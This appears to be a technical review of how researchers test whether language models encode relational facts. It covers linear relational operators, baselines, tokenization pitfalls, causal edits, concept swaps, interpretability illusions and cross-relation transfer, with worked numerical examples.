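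The answers in a dataset can affect a score, as the relations that fit the prediction worst show. Rohweder and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 28 relations and found three with faithfulness far above it: first names and genders (by 29 percentage points), people and their universities (26), and landmarks and continents (24). The relations furthest below the line were people and their fathers (38 points), people and their mothers (30), and companies and their chief executives (26).

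Much of this pattern follows object cardinality, the mean number of subjects that share one object. It is 189 for continents and about 1 for fathers, mothers and chief executives. The higher the cardinality, the more faithfulness tended to exceed the prediction, with a correlation of 0.60. When there are only a few possible answers, an operator can often produce the right one even if it isn't prominent in the subject's hidden state. The operator usually fails, whatever the state contains, when there are hundreds of answers and nearly every subject has its own.

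Always guessing the most common answer (the majority baseline) can score well when a relation has few possible answers. The dataset has 19 first names and two genders, so always guessing the more common gender is right for at least 10 names, or 53%. The operator also scored 53%, though the comparison is exact only if the model itself answers with just two different tokens, one for each gender. For continents, the operator scored 92%, but Merullo and colleagues noticed that 74% of the landmarks in the dataset are in Antarctica.

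Universities belong in this group despite their cardinality of only 1.3, because faithfulness compares only first tokens and the model begins its answer with "University" for 54 of the 91 people, or 59%. The operator's faithfulness was also 59%. The operator may have matched the model on a different set of people, but the score isn't evidence that it distinguishes one university from another.

### Shared first words

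Cardinality counts full names, so it doesn't show when different names start with the same token. To find these overlaps, Rohweder and colleagues calculated the share of a relation's distinct objects whose first token also begins another object. This share exceeded 25% for 6 of the dataset's 47 relations and was highest for mothers (61%), fathers (58%) and universities (45%).

But operators for mothers and fathers scored only 7%. Shared first tokens raise a score substantially only when one of them is very common, and parents presumably have many different first names. A researcher should therefore compute the majority baseline from first tokens, using those of the model's own answers when the score is faithfulness.

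Tokenization can also produce a high score that doesn't reflect the relation at all. Operators for presidents' birth years and election years first scored 100%, but only because the model's tokenizer separates the space before a year from its digits, so the operator and the model had both predicted a space. When the researchers moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 74% and 79%. With the faulty scores, the headline correlation would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

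First-token scoring can also reject right answers and accept wrong ones. For India, "Delhi" fails to match "New Delhi". For Palau, the first token of the capital, Ngerulmud, is the single letter "N", so any output that begins with that token passes. Reading a sample of the tokens that a test counts as correct takes almost no effort and would reveal all of these faults.

### What a score of 72% can hide

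Suppose a researcher tests a decoder for native languages on 100 people. Seventy speak French, and five each speak English, German, Italian, Polish, Russian and Spanish. The decoder gets 72 right. Choosing at random among the seven languages would get about 14 right, but always answering "French" would get 70. The 95% Wilson interval for the decoder's accuracy runs from 63% to 80%, which includes the 70% scored by always answering "French".

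The choice of baseline can change how strong a result looks even more than this. Ravfogel and colleagues put the chance of guessing the right token from the whole vocabulary at about 1 in 100,000. The majority baselines on their T-REx test are more than 10,000 times higher.

A decoder that scores close to the majority baseline may still have learned something. For example, if 70 of 100 people speak French, the baseline is 70 correct answers, and two very different decoders could both get 72. Decoder A answers "French" for 98 people and correctly identifies one German speaker and one Italian speaker. Decoder B answers "French" for only 54 people, and gets 50 of the 70 French speakers and 22 of the other 30 people right.

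| Measure | Decoder A | Decoder B | Always "French" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 people | 72% | 72% | 70% |
| French speakers | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| Speakers of other languages | 7% | 73% | 0% |
| Average of the seven languages' scores | 20% | 73% | 14% |
| Expected score after shuffling the true languages | 69% | 40% | 70% |

Scoring each object separately shows a difference between the decoders that isn't visible in the overall score. Decoder A is hardly better than always giving the same answer, while decoder B works about equally well for French and for the rest. The smaller languages have only five speakers each, so their individual scores are very rough (4 out of 5 has an interval from 38% to 96%), and the pooled result for the 30 people is more reliable.

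Balancing the objects would also distinguish the two decoders, which scored equally on the full test of 100 people. With five speakers of each of the seven languages, the test has 35 people, of whom decoder A should get about 7 right (interval 10% to 36%) and decoder B about 26 (58% to 86%). This discards 65 French speakers. The researcher can instead keep all 100 people and average the seven languages' scores.

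For the last row of the table, the researcher keeps each decoder's answers and reassigns the true languages at random. Decoder A's score barely drops, because it hardly depends on who speaks which language. The researcher can shuffle a probe's training pairs in the same way to measure how much the probe gains from learning which answers are common.

### A result withdrawn after guessing "French"

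One such case appears in *Verified Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2026), a self-published preprint that is not peer reviewed. The project tried to decode facts from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-1.5B and accepted a decoded fact only if a large database independently supported it. It accepted 55 facts about native languages, and all 55 were correct.

A later check proposed "French" for every person. The same filter accepted 63 of those proposals, and 56 of them (88.9%) were correct. The preprint withdrew its headline result, and none of its six relations met the standards set in advance once such checks were in place. The decoder may still have added something, since its 55 out of 55 is better than 56 out of 63, but guessing "French" every time achieved most of the apparent success without using the person's hidden state.

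The preprint already included a control, but it couldn't detect the problem. It skipped the operator and looked for the entities closest to the subject's vector, much like Linzen's nearest-neighbour check. For native languages, the right object was among the ten closest 0.0% of the time without the operator and 89.6% with it. For capitals, the figures were 22.4% and 24.4%. The control therefore showed that the result for capitals was weak, but only the constant guess showed this for languages.

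Invented subjects can reveal a default answer too. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about made-up people, places and things, such as Tedoso Hall, which one answer placed in the United States. Models were more likely to answer, instead of declining, when a linear map with an offset fitted the relation well. Across 15 relations, the correlation was between 0.58 and 0.84, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some relations have a few very likely answers, which may explain part of this. Running a decoder on a few dozen invented names would show which objects it returns when there is no fact to find, and how much of its score on real subjects comes from those objects.

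### Common answers in the fitting pairs

A common answer can also distort the estimate. Rohweder and colleagues tested this with 100 people, 69 of them French speakers. Their readout subtracts the hidden states of eight reference people, and they varied how many of those eight spoke French. When none did, the median rank of the token "French" for French-speaking subjects was 47. It worsened to 115 when four did and to 665 when all eight did, because the subtraction removed the answer that the subjects and the reference people shared.

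For the people who spoke other languages, the French reference group worked best. The median rank of the model's answer was about 6 when the reference group had eight French speakers and about 93 when it had none. So no single group was best for everyone. Without the subtraction, the readout hardly changed with the reference group.

An LRE doesn't perform this subtraction in the same way, so the numbers don't apply to it. But they show why a researcher should report which objects occur in the fitting pairs and try a second sample of pairs with a different mix of objects.

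### Names that call up someone else

A pair can be correct in the dataset and still test the wrong fact if the model takes the subject's name to mean something else. Rohweder and colleagues found this when comparing their readout with the LRE fact by fact. Within a relation, the median correlation between the two was only 0.24, and for universities it was −0.40. The readout was much better at predicting which relations would do well than which pairs would.

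The paper gives several examples in which an ambiguous name may have caused the error. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the top token for him was the beginning of "whistleblower" or a related word, which suggests the law firm Thommessen. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the readout returned words about machining, because CNC also stands for computerized numerical control.

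These examples are convincing, but there are few of them. The researchers did not correct the names and check whether the correlations rose, so the weak match could also mean that the readout is a poor guide to individual facts. A direct test would add a short description to each ambiguous name and repeat the measurement.

Hernandez and colleagues keep only the pairs that the model answers correctly, which removes some of these confusions but not those in which the wrong person has the same object. For example, a model that confuses an obscure French actor with a famous French politician will still give the right native language. This is another reason to be wary of relations with a few common answers.

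### Assembling a varied set

The objects should be spread widely enough that always giving the same answer doesn't score well. Cardinality is a poor guide because it is an average. If 100 people speak 20 languages between them, one each, the cardinality is 5 whether each language has five speakers or one of them has 81. The share of objects that start with the most common first token is more informative. For one-to-one relations such as "capital of", this share is low, and the nearest-neighbour control matters more.

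The test set should include both famous and obscure subjects, scored separately, because an operator that works for France may fail for Palau. It should also include different types of subject where the relation allows. A test of "located in" could include cities, museums and mountains, and a test of native languages could include scientists and athletes as well as actors. The set also needs pairs for which similar relations have different answers. In the LRE dataset, 18 countries appear under both "capital" and "largest city", but only 9 have different answers to the two questions, so the other 9 can't show which relation an operator has captured.

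Both the full answers and the tokens that the test compares should be distinct. When many objects share a first word, as universities do, a researcher can restrict the set to objects with different first tokens or let the model write out complete answers. Rohweder and colleagues recommend scoring complete answers but did not test a method for doing so.

Finally, the model should identify each subject correctly. Researchers can check this roughly by asking the model who or what the subject is. They need to repeat the check for each model because two models may interpret the same name differently. The check will tend to remove obscure subjects, which the set also needs. Gladkova and colleagues faced a similar conflict when they built BATS. A list of animals whose names have no other meaning would consist mostly of rare words like "aardvark", so they kept "dog" and "cat", which are also verbs,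 and removed only clearly ambiguous cases such as the name Muhammad. With a language model, researchers can keep more of the obscure names by adding a description, as in "the actor Barry Sobel", as long as the description doesn't give away the answer.

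## Changing the hidden states and watching the answer

Even with a well-chosen set of pairs, an object that a researcher can decode may play no part in the model's answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found an example in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave it eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. When the passage was in Spanish, they could read the word "Spanish" from the hidden states about equally often in all four kinds of task. They then swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the pattern for "French" while the model ran. The model now said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish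 and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. Decoding alone would not have shown which tasks depended on the pattern for "Spanish".

An intervention can show whether the hidden state affects the answer, because the prompt stays the same and only the state changes. In an ordinary run, the word "France" affects both the answer and the "Paris" that can be read from the state, so the two occur together even if neither causes the other. If researchers change the state and the answer changes accordingly, the change is sufficient to move the answer, in Joshi and colleagues' terms. To test whether the model also needs the information in that part of the state, researchers remove it.

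### Editing with an inverted operator

To test whether a model uses a relation, Hernandez and colleagues run their linear relational embeddings (LREs) backwards. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", and it answers "guitar" for Cat Stevens. Let s and s′ be the hidden states at the two names, and o and o′ the final states from which the model produces the two instruments. If the LRE is a good approximation, then o = βWs + b and o′ = βWs′ + b. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the offset b:

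o′ − o = βW(s′ − s), so s′ − s = (1/β)W⁻¹(o′ − o).

The right-hand side gives the change that should make the model answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar. Hernandez and colleagues add it to the hidden state at the last token of his name, then run the rest of the model. They leave out the factor 1/β because they found that edits had to be magnified to work well. In GPT-J, this makes the edit 2.25 times larger.

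The ordinary inverse W⁻¹ would amplify noise. Any matrix can be split into channels, each of which takes one direction in the subject's state, multiplies it by a number called a singular value, and sends it to one direction in the output. The inverse divides by these numbers, so if two channels have singular values of 10 and 0.01, an error of 0.1 in the output becomes an error of 0.01 in the first and 10 in the second. Hernandez and colleagues therefore invert only the channels with the largest singular values. They need to keep enough channels to preserve the meaningful directions, but few enough to limit the noise. Out of 4,096 channels, they kept 68 for capitals and 198 for instruments.

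An edit succeeds if the first token of the new object becomes the model's most probable next token. Edits succeeded 81% of the time on average across relations, while average faithfulness was 59%. Some relations had a much wider gap:

| Relation | Distinct objects | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Country to currency | 23 | 58% | 98% |
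| City to country | 21 | 44% | 89% |
| Person to instrument | 6 | 59% | 76% |
| Occupation to gender | 2 | 98% | 100% |
| Person to mother | 962 | 14% | 39% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% |

Hernandez and colleagues compared these edits with three simpler replacements. One replaces the state at "Miles Davis" with the entire state at "Cat Stevens", which should work at least as well as any approximation of it. The other two replace the subject's state with a representation of the answer, either the final state that produced "guitar" or the output layer's vector for that word. For the relations they plotted layer by layer, the LRE edits did about as well as copying the entire state, and their results differed from those of the two answer replacements. The edits are therefore unlikely to work by simply inserting "guitar" into the subject's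 state.

But the comparison does not show that an edit changes only the instrument, because the success criterion counts only the answer to the edited question. A researcher could ask the edited model where Miles Davis was born. If it no longer answers Alton, Illinois, the edit has changed more than the instrument.

### Why edits succeed where the operator fails

Edit success was higher than faithfulness in 44 of the 46 relations with scores, partly because editing is easier. To be faithful, the LRE must produce the right object from the subject's state alone, with both the matrix and the offset accurate enough to rank that object first in the whole vocabulary. In an edit, the offset cancels out and the researcher supplies the final state for "guitar". The matrix only has to give roughly the right direction for the change, and the model's later layers can turn that into a definite answer.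 This may be why edits to a city's country worked 89% of the time, although the LRE produced the right country only 44% of the time.

Edits also succeed more easily when a relation has few possible objects. The relation between occupations and genders has only two, so an edit that merely weakens the original answer may be enough to produce the other one. For chief executives, with 287 objects, edits succeeded 31% of the time, though the operator's faithfulness was only 6%. Edits can therefore succeed moderately often even when the operator describes the relation very poorly.

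Finally, Hernandez and colleagues chose each relation's layer and number of channels to maximize edit success, so the 81% is a best score from many settings. The 59% is the faithfulness at those same settings, which were not chosen to maximize it.

The correlation of 0.84 between the two scores also depends on these settings, and was 0.74 with the settings that gave the best faithfulness. Edits stop working at earlier layers than the operator does. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that by the later layers, attention heads have already passed information about Miles Davis to the tokens after his name, so changing the state at his name comes too late. The settings with the best faithfulness can use those later layers.

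The correlation of 0.84 in GPT-J is partly a result of tuning, because the researchers chose the scale β for each model to make the two scores agree as well as possible. At β = 1, the correlation was 0.58. But they used the same β for all the relations in a model, which leaves little room for overfitting, and the tuned correlations in GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B were nearly the same, at 0.85 and 0.83. The agreement between the scores is therefore probably real, but it is not an independent check on the method.

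### What the matrix and the offset contribute

The offset cancels out of an edit, so a successful edit is evidence only about the matrix. Rohweder and colleagues examined the two parts separately in OLMo-3-7B by adding the offset from one relation's operator to the matrix term βWs from another's and checking which relation's object came out. This experiment recombines parts of the fitted operators without changing the model's own states, so it can show how the operators work but not how the model itself works.

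The two relations must have the same subjects but different answers. Rohweder and colleagues paired capitals with largest cities, using 22 countries where the two differ and the model knows both, such as Australia, Brazil and Turkey. They also paired the sports and playing positions of 24 athletes. The table shows how often each combination gave the true object of the relation that supplied the offset, judged by the first token.

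| Relation supplying the offset | Subjects | Own matrix | Matrix from the paired relation | Matrix from a neutral prompt | Offset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Playing position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

With the offset for capitals and the matrix for largest cities, the operator still produced 12 capitals, while the offset alone produced none. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that the offset captures the relation and the matrix term supplies information about the subject. That is plausible because the offset includes the average final state that the model reaches when it outputs the capitals of other countries.

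If they are right, the matrix for "capital of" is much less specific to capitals than its name suggests. But "largest city of" is a very similar relation, and when Rohweder and colleagues took the matrix from a prompt about currencies, the operator named only 6 capitals and 5 largest cities. The best test would pair fathers with mothers, because both answers are people's names and the two relations share 748 subjects in the dataset. However, the operators for these two relations almost never give the right name, so there are no working operators to recombine.

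The counts are also too small to support fine distinctions. For largest cities, the borrowed matrix lost 4 of the 12 correct answers and gained none. If the two matrices were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur one time in eight. Rohweder and colleagues also picked the scale of 3 after inspecting an earlier version of the analysis on the same athletes and some of the same countries, so the choice was not independent.

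Some results depended heavily on which subjects supplied the offset, so a single draw of eight subjects is not enough for this kind of test. Rohweder and colleagues recalculated the offset 500 times, each time from a random group of eight subjects outside the test, and kept the matrix terms fixed. For playing positions, the operator with its own matrix got between 17 and 20 of the 24 athletes right. With the matrix from the neutral prompt "X is known for", it got between 7 and 20. The lowest score is no better than that of the offset alone, which always got 7. Someone who had drawn only the best group would have concluded that the neutral matrix works as well as the real one. For capitals, the range was 1 to 8 of 22.

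### Adding a relation with a function vector

An LRE edit moves the state towards that of a different subject, while a function vector keeps the subject and changes the task the model performs on it. Todd and colleagues introduced the method in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). A model can work out a task from examples. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", it will usually continue with "Lima". Todd and colleagues looked for attention heads that carry information about which task the examples demonstrate.

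For each task, they run the model on many such prompts and average the output of every head at the last token. They then choose heads with a second set of prompts in which the objects are shuffled, such as "France: Tokyo, Japan: Cairo, Peru:". These examples no longer demonstrate the relation, so the model is less likely to answer "Lima". Next they replace a single head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measure the improvement:

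effect of the head = P(Lima, with the average inserted) − P(Lima, without it).

They average this effect over prompts and tasks and keep the heads with the largest effects, ten of them in GPT-J. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task. To test the vector, they add it to the hidden state at the last token of a prompt with no examples, such as "Peru:", and check whether the model gives the capital. They built more than 40 tasks, including capitals, antonyms and translation. Adding a task's vector often made the model perform that task, both in prompts with no examples and in ordinary sentences.

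Success shows that a compact signal is enough to start the task. The vector is an average over many countries and contains nothing particular about Peru, so the model must find "Lima" itself. A function vector is therefore good evidence that the model can receive "give the capital" as an instruction separate from the country, but it provides little evidence about how the model then retrieves the capital.

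The result also doesn't establish what the vector represents. Joshi and colleagues note that adding a vector can give a researcher control over a model's behaviour, but the vector may combine several concepts or work through a shortcut. They ask for further evidence, such as specificity and success in new settings, to support the claim that a vector corresponds to something the model uses for one concept. They cite Todd and colleagues as an example of success in new settings. For capitals, a test of specificity would again need countries such as Australia, where the capital is not the largest city.

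### Switching off neurons

Adding a vector tests what is sufficient. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), Liu and colleagues tested what is necessary by switching off neurons in Llama 2 models. They compared how active each neuron was on prompts for different relations and switched off those most associated with one relation. They then tested the models on facts not used to select the neurons, both for that relation and for others.

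Switching off the selected neurons impaired recall of the relation's facts, and switching off more of them impaired it further. No single neuron represented the relation by itself. Some neurons mattered for several relations, including ones with little obvious connection, and switching off one relation's neurons sometimes improved recall for another.

The harm to held-out facts is evidence that the neurons serve more than the facts used to find them. The overlap between relations means that the neurons are relation-specific only to a degree. Accuracy could also drop because the neurons help the model recognise the subject or phrase its answer. A fair test would compare the drop with the effect of switching off the same number of equally active neurons that are less associated with the relation.

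### Swapping one country for another

If a model stores facts about France in a form that several relations can use, one change to the hidden state should alter its answers about France's capital, language and continent together. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues calculated a direction in a hidden state for each word in the model's vocabulary. Moving the state in that direction makes the model more likely, on average over 1,000 prompts, to output that word at the current position or any later one. Like an LRE, the calculation uses derivatives of the model's final states, but it isn't specific to any relation.

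To swap France for China, they measure how much of each word's direction the state contains and exchange the two amounts. If V is the matrix with the two directions as its columns and h is the hidden state, the amounts are

c = V†h,

where V† is the pseudoinverse of V, a generalised inverse for matrices that aren't square. The new state is

h + V(c_swapped − c),

where c_swapped has the two numbers in reverse order. A state with 5 units of "France" and 1 of "China" therefore ends up with 1 and 5. Anything in the state at right angles to both directions stays the same. They make this swap at every token and across a band of middle layers, whatever the question.

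In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, the same swap made Claude Sonnet 4.5 give China's capital, language and continent in answer to questions about France. They then ran a larger test with four kinds of concept (countries, months, animals and number words). Each kind had four questions and four concepts, which make 12 ordered pairs, so there were 4 × 4 × 12 = 192 swaps. The answer for the new concept became the model's first choice in 76 of them (40%), and in 101 (53%) when they doubled the strength of the swap.

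Swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. They tended to fail when the original state contained little of the original word's direction. For numbers, the model may calculate with some other representation, or its representation may not line up with the direction for the number word. The averages also come from few cases. Only 48 of the 192 swaps involve countries, and they reuse the same four countries and four questions, so the result is weak evidence about countries in general.

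A swap could also succeed because the direction for "China" includes some of the direction for "Beijing", so that the swap inserts the answer along with the country. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with questions that have an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 such prompts, swaps to a randomly chosen alternative succeeded 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer. If the first swap had worked by inserting the answer, the two should have taken effect at the same depth.

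They also found that most of what a probe detects can be irrelevant to the answer. For 90 questions with an intermediate step, they built a probe for the unstated concept and split its direction into a combination of up to 25 word directions and a remainder. The combination accounted for about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when they also held the word directions for the concept at their original values.

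The successful swaps suggest that questions about a country's capital, language and continent can all draw on a shared representation of the country. They are difficult to explain if the model stores each fact as a separate string. But a swap changes the subject, so it doesn't show how the model gets from China to Beijing. It also shows only that the model can use these word directions. Gurnee and colleagues list recall of a single fact among the tasks that Claude can do without them. The model may therefore normally find the capital of France through the rest of its hidden state, even though it responds to "China" when a researcher writes it in strongly enough.

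Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Claude, because Anthropic does not release Claude's hidden states. They can apply the method to open models, as Rohweder and colleagues did when they adapted it for their own readout. A useful replication would use one open model and many more than four countries, and report the results for each relation separately.

### Effects through a pathway the model does not use

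*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov and colleagues, 2023) raised a general objection to experiments that change a hidden state only along one or a few directions. Such an intervention can work through an unusual route, producing exactly the predicted answer even though the model's ordinary behaviour does not depend on those directions.

For example, suppose that a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for France and −1 for Italy. Later layers use only the second, and a negative value there would make the model answer "Rome". But the second number is zero for every country, because the model normally finds capitals in another way. France is therefore at (1, 0) and Italy at (−1, 0).

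A researcher who searches for a direction that switches the answer may find the diagonal, which points equally along both numbers. Replacing France's component along the diagonal with Italy's changes the state by (−1, −1) and moves it to (0, −1). The second number is now negative, so the model answers "Rome". The answer switches because the replacement turns a difference in the first number, which the model doesn't use, into a change in the second, which is normally zero. The researcher could therefore mistake the diagonal for the direction in which the model stores the country.

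Changing each number on its own would reveal this, because only the combination changes the answer. Copying only Italy's first number has no effect because no layer uses it, and copying only the second has no effect because it is zero for both countries.

An LRE edit is partly protected against relying on directions that later layers ignore, because the low-rank inverse calculates changes only along directions to which the model's output is sensitive. But the calculation doesn't ensure that real subjects differ much along those directions. To check this, a researcher could measure how much of the difference between the states at "Miles Davis" and "Cat Stevens" lies along them.

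The concept swaps worked best when the original word's direction was already strongly present in the state. This counts against a silent pathway, because a silent direction would be nearly absent. The extra successes at double strength are weaker evidence, because doubling the change can push the state beyond the values it takes in ordinary runs.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion would also rule out explanations that most researchers would accept, and that the cases found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the interventions. A model can, for example, spread one concept over several directions that each have little effect alone. The small example above shows that changing the answer as predicted is not enough evidence, although it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real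 models. A researcher should also test the parts of a direction separately or hold a suspected alternative route fixed, as Gurnee and colleagues did with their probes.

### Claims that go beyond the method

Two audits have looked at how carefully researchers describe such evidence. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu checked whether papers state the assumptions an intervention needs to support a causal conclusion, such as that changing a state does not activate a normally silent pathway. None of the ten papers they selected had a section setting out these assumptions. Five treated a performance score, such as the size of an intervention's effect, as support for a causal claim without discussing the assumptions separately, and three more did so in part.

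Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers. Between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted a score for assumptions in this way, depending on how disagreements between the coders were resolved. Under the stricter rule, only two of the seven papers on replacing activations did so, and Lin and Liu credit earlier work on misleading interventions for the low number. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have known whether a paper discussed its assumptions in the main text. The larger audit is therefore evidence about abstracts only.

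In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of each claim with the strength of the method behind it. They sorted the methods into three levels. Probing is on the lowest level, and the second includes replacing activations, switching off components and adding vectors. The third is for methods that show what would have happened in a particular case, or that a mechanism is necessary or unique. They then placed each claim on the same scale according to its wording. "Is decodable from" belongs to the lowest level, "causally affects" to the second, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" to the third.

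Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%) were worded at a higher level than their method supported. The gap was one level for 76 of these, typically because an intervention was described as if it had revealed the mechanism. The gap was two levels for the other 23, such as when a probe was described as showing what a model encodes.

Language models did most of the labelling, and Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main set of labels. People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers and corrected 16% of those, mostly to fix the recorded location of the claim. When seven models labelled all the claims from the same instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%, so the figure for the whole field could easily be a third or two-thirds. Claude Opus 4.5 found a gap in 42% of the claims in this test and 53.5% in the original session,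 where it had more tools and human oversight.

The labels are also based on literal wording, and a claim that a model "may encode" something counts the same as a claim that it does. Joshi and colleagues warn against using the result to call the underlying findings unreliable. Their paper is inconsistent about "encodes", one of the most common verbs. The labelling instructions place it on the highest level, but the checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. A researcher who trains a probe and writes that a model encodes capitals would therefore pass the checklist, even though the claim would have the largest possible gap in the pilot.

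## Transfer to other relations

An operator fitted on cities and their countries may capture a broader relation, such as the one between a thing and the country people associate with it. Testing more cities won't reveal this, because almost every city is in the country people associate with it, but applying the operator to the subjects of another relation might. If it maps "sushi" to "Japan", then "city in country" is too narrow a name for the relation it captures.

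In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a whole dataset at once, which they call cross-evaluation. They fit one operator for each relation, applied every operator to the subjects of every relation, and put the scores in a grid with a row for each operator and a column for each relation's subjects. For the 47 relations that Hernandez and colleagues collected, the grid has 2,209 scores, 47 of which are for operators applied to their own relations.

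They call the score faithfulness, but they compare the operator's output with the first token of the true object, not with the model's answer. An operator that reproduces a model's mistake therefore gets no credit. On this measure, operators estimated by Hernandez and colleagues' method averaged 0.41 in GPT-J, the main model in both studies. Hernandez and colleagues reported an average of 59%, but they measured agreement with the model on facts it answered correctly, so the two figures aren't comparable.

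### Which questions the operators could answer

In the original dataset, most operators did best on their own relation and scored low elsewhere, but several scores on other relations exceeded 0.7. Some of these overlaps are unsurprising. Three relations link occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics to the gender people associate with them, and the operator for each one also worked on the other two. Other overlaps are harder to explain, such as the operator for a word's first letter also working for superlatives.

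To study such overlaps, Christ and colleagues built an extended set of 79 relations, many of which they expected to share a property. The groups did not all behave as expected:

| Expected property | Examples of relations | Did operators work across the group? |
|---|---|---|
| Country | landmark to country, language to country | yes |
| Antonym | adjective to its opposite, noun to its opposite | yes |
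| Year | war to starting year, ruler to year of coronation | yes |
| Gender | occupation to gender, actor to gender | only within two subgroups |
| Age | sheep to lamb, famous person to age at death | no |
| Copying | chip to manufacturer, theorem to mathematician | yes, despite unrelated meanings |

The gender relations split into one subgroup about roles (occupations, degrees and characteristics) and another about named individuals (actors, athletes, authors, scientists and characters). Within the role subgroup, every operator scored around 0.65 on every relation, and the occupations operator scored higher on characteristics than the characteristics operator did.

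Christ and colleagues conclude that the operators extract broad properties, such as "country of X", and don't encode individual relations. The Rényi Institute's *Our work on how LLMs store relations selected as NeurIPS Spotlight paper*, a summary for general readers, describes many of the operators as overlapping in this way. That description fits the extended set, which the researchers designed to contain overlaps, but not the original 47 relations, few of which overlapped.

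### One small model for many relations

If operators share properties, storing a full matrix for each relation is wasteful. For GPT-J, the 47 matrices have about 788 million entries in total. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a single shared model, called a tensor network, that builds every relation's matrix from the same ingredients. In its simpler version, the matrix for relation R is

W(R) = a₁(R)M₁ + a₂(R)M₂ + … + aₖ(R)Mₖ.

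All relations share the matrices M₁ to Mₖ, and a vector representing each relation determines its weights a₁ to aₖ. The shared matrices are compressed so that they map a limited number of directions in the subject's state to a limited number in the output. With eight shared matrices and 100 directions on each side, the whole model has about 932,000 parameters.

Networks with fewer than a million parameters scored higher than the 47 full matrices that Hernandez and colleagues' method estimated. That comparison favours the networks, because they trained on the true objects until their scores stopped improving, while the older method used only eight pairs per relation. In a fairer comparison, the networks also did better than compressed matrices that the researchers trained separately for each relation with the same objective.

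The compression is only limited evidence for the claim about properties. It worked on the original 47 relations, where few operators could replace one another, so the network must also use some other regularity in the matrices. Christ and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

They also tested the network on new pairs from the relations it had trained on. On the extended set, its average score was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for a majority baseline. It beat the baseline on 49 relations, equalled it on 8 and fell below it on 22. If the relations were independent, a split as uneven as 49 to 22 would occur by chance about twice in a thousand times. The result for any one relation is much less certain, because there may be few test pairs. The researchers held out a quarter of each relation's pairs when they tested on the original dataset. About two-thirds of the relations in the extended set have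 40 pairs or fewer, so the same split would leave at most ten test pairs for each of them.

### Relations left out of training

A stricter test leaves out whole relations. Christ and colleagues trained the network on a random three-quarters of the relations in the extended set, then used it to build operators for the other 20. The network received the vector for each new relation but none of that relation's pairs, so it could only combine its shared matrices in a new proportion.

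The resulting operators beat the majority baseline on 15 of the 20 relations (95% Wilson interval 53% to 89%). They beat operators estimated directly from pairs of the new relation on 12 of the 20 (39% to 78%). The second interval includes 50%, so that comparison doesn't show which method is better.

Christ and colleagues found that the network succeeded only when a new relation was so close to one in training that their operators were practically interchangeable. For a relation such as "landmark in country", it could reuse what it had learned from relations involving cities or languages. A random split makes this easy because the extended set has eight relations in the country group, and the chance that a split leaves out all the others along with a given one is about 1 in 50,000. Leaving out the entire group would test whether the network can construct a property it has never seen.

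Arithmetic gave much better results. The researchers made 50 relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 13", with between 101 and 201 pairs each. On relations left out of training, the network averaged 0.96 over three runs, close to its 0.992 on the training relations. When they replaced the relations' vectors with random ones, the network still memorised its training pairs but did far worse on new pairs. With the original vectors, it therefore relied on their content and didn't treat them as arbitrary labels.

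This is good evidence that operators can follow a regular pattern across relations. But the network was trained on "plus 6" and "plus 8", so it may only need to interpolate to get "plus 7". A harder test would leave a whole range out of training, such as every addition above 15. Relations such as "capital of" and "currency of" have no numerical order, so the network couldn't interpolate between them in the same way.

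### Overlap from shared answers

Two operators can seem interchangeable merely because their relations have the same few answers. Suppose an operator for occupations answers "man" 80% of the time, and "man" is correct for 70% of the characteristics on which a researcher tests it. If its answers had no connection with the individual subjects, its expected score would be

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

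A score of 0.65 would then be almost no evidence of a shared gender property. Sampling error weakens it further, because the occupation relation has only 19 pairs, and 12 correct out of 19 has a confidence interval from 41% to 81%.

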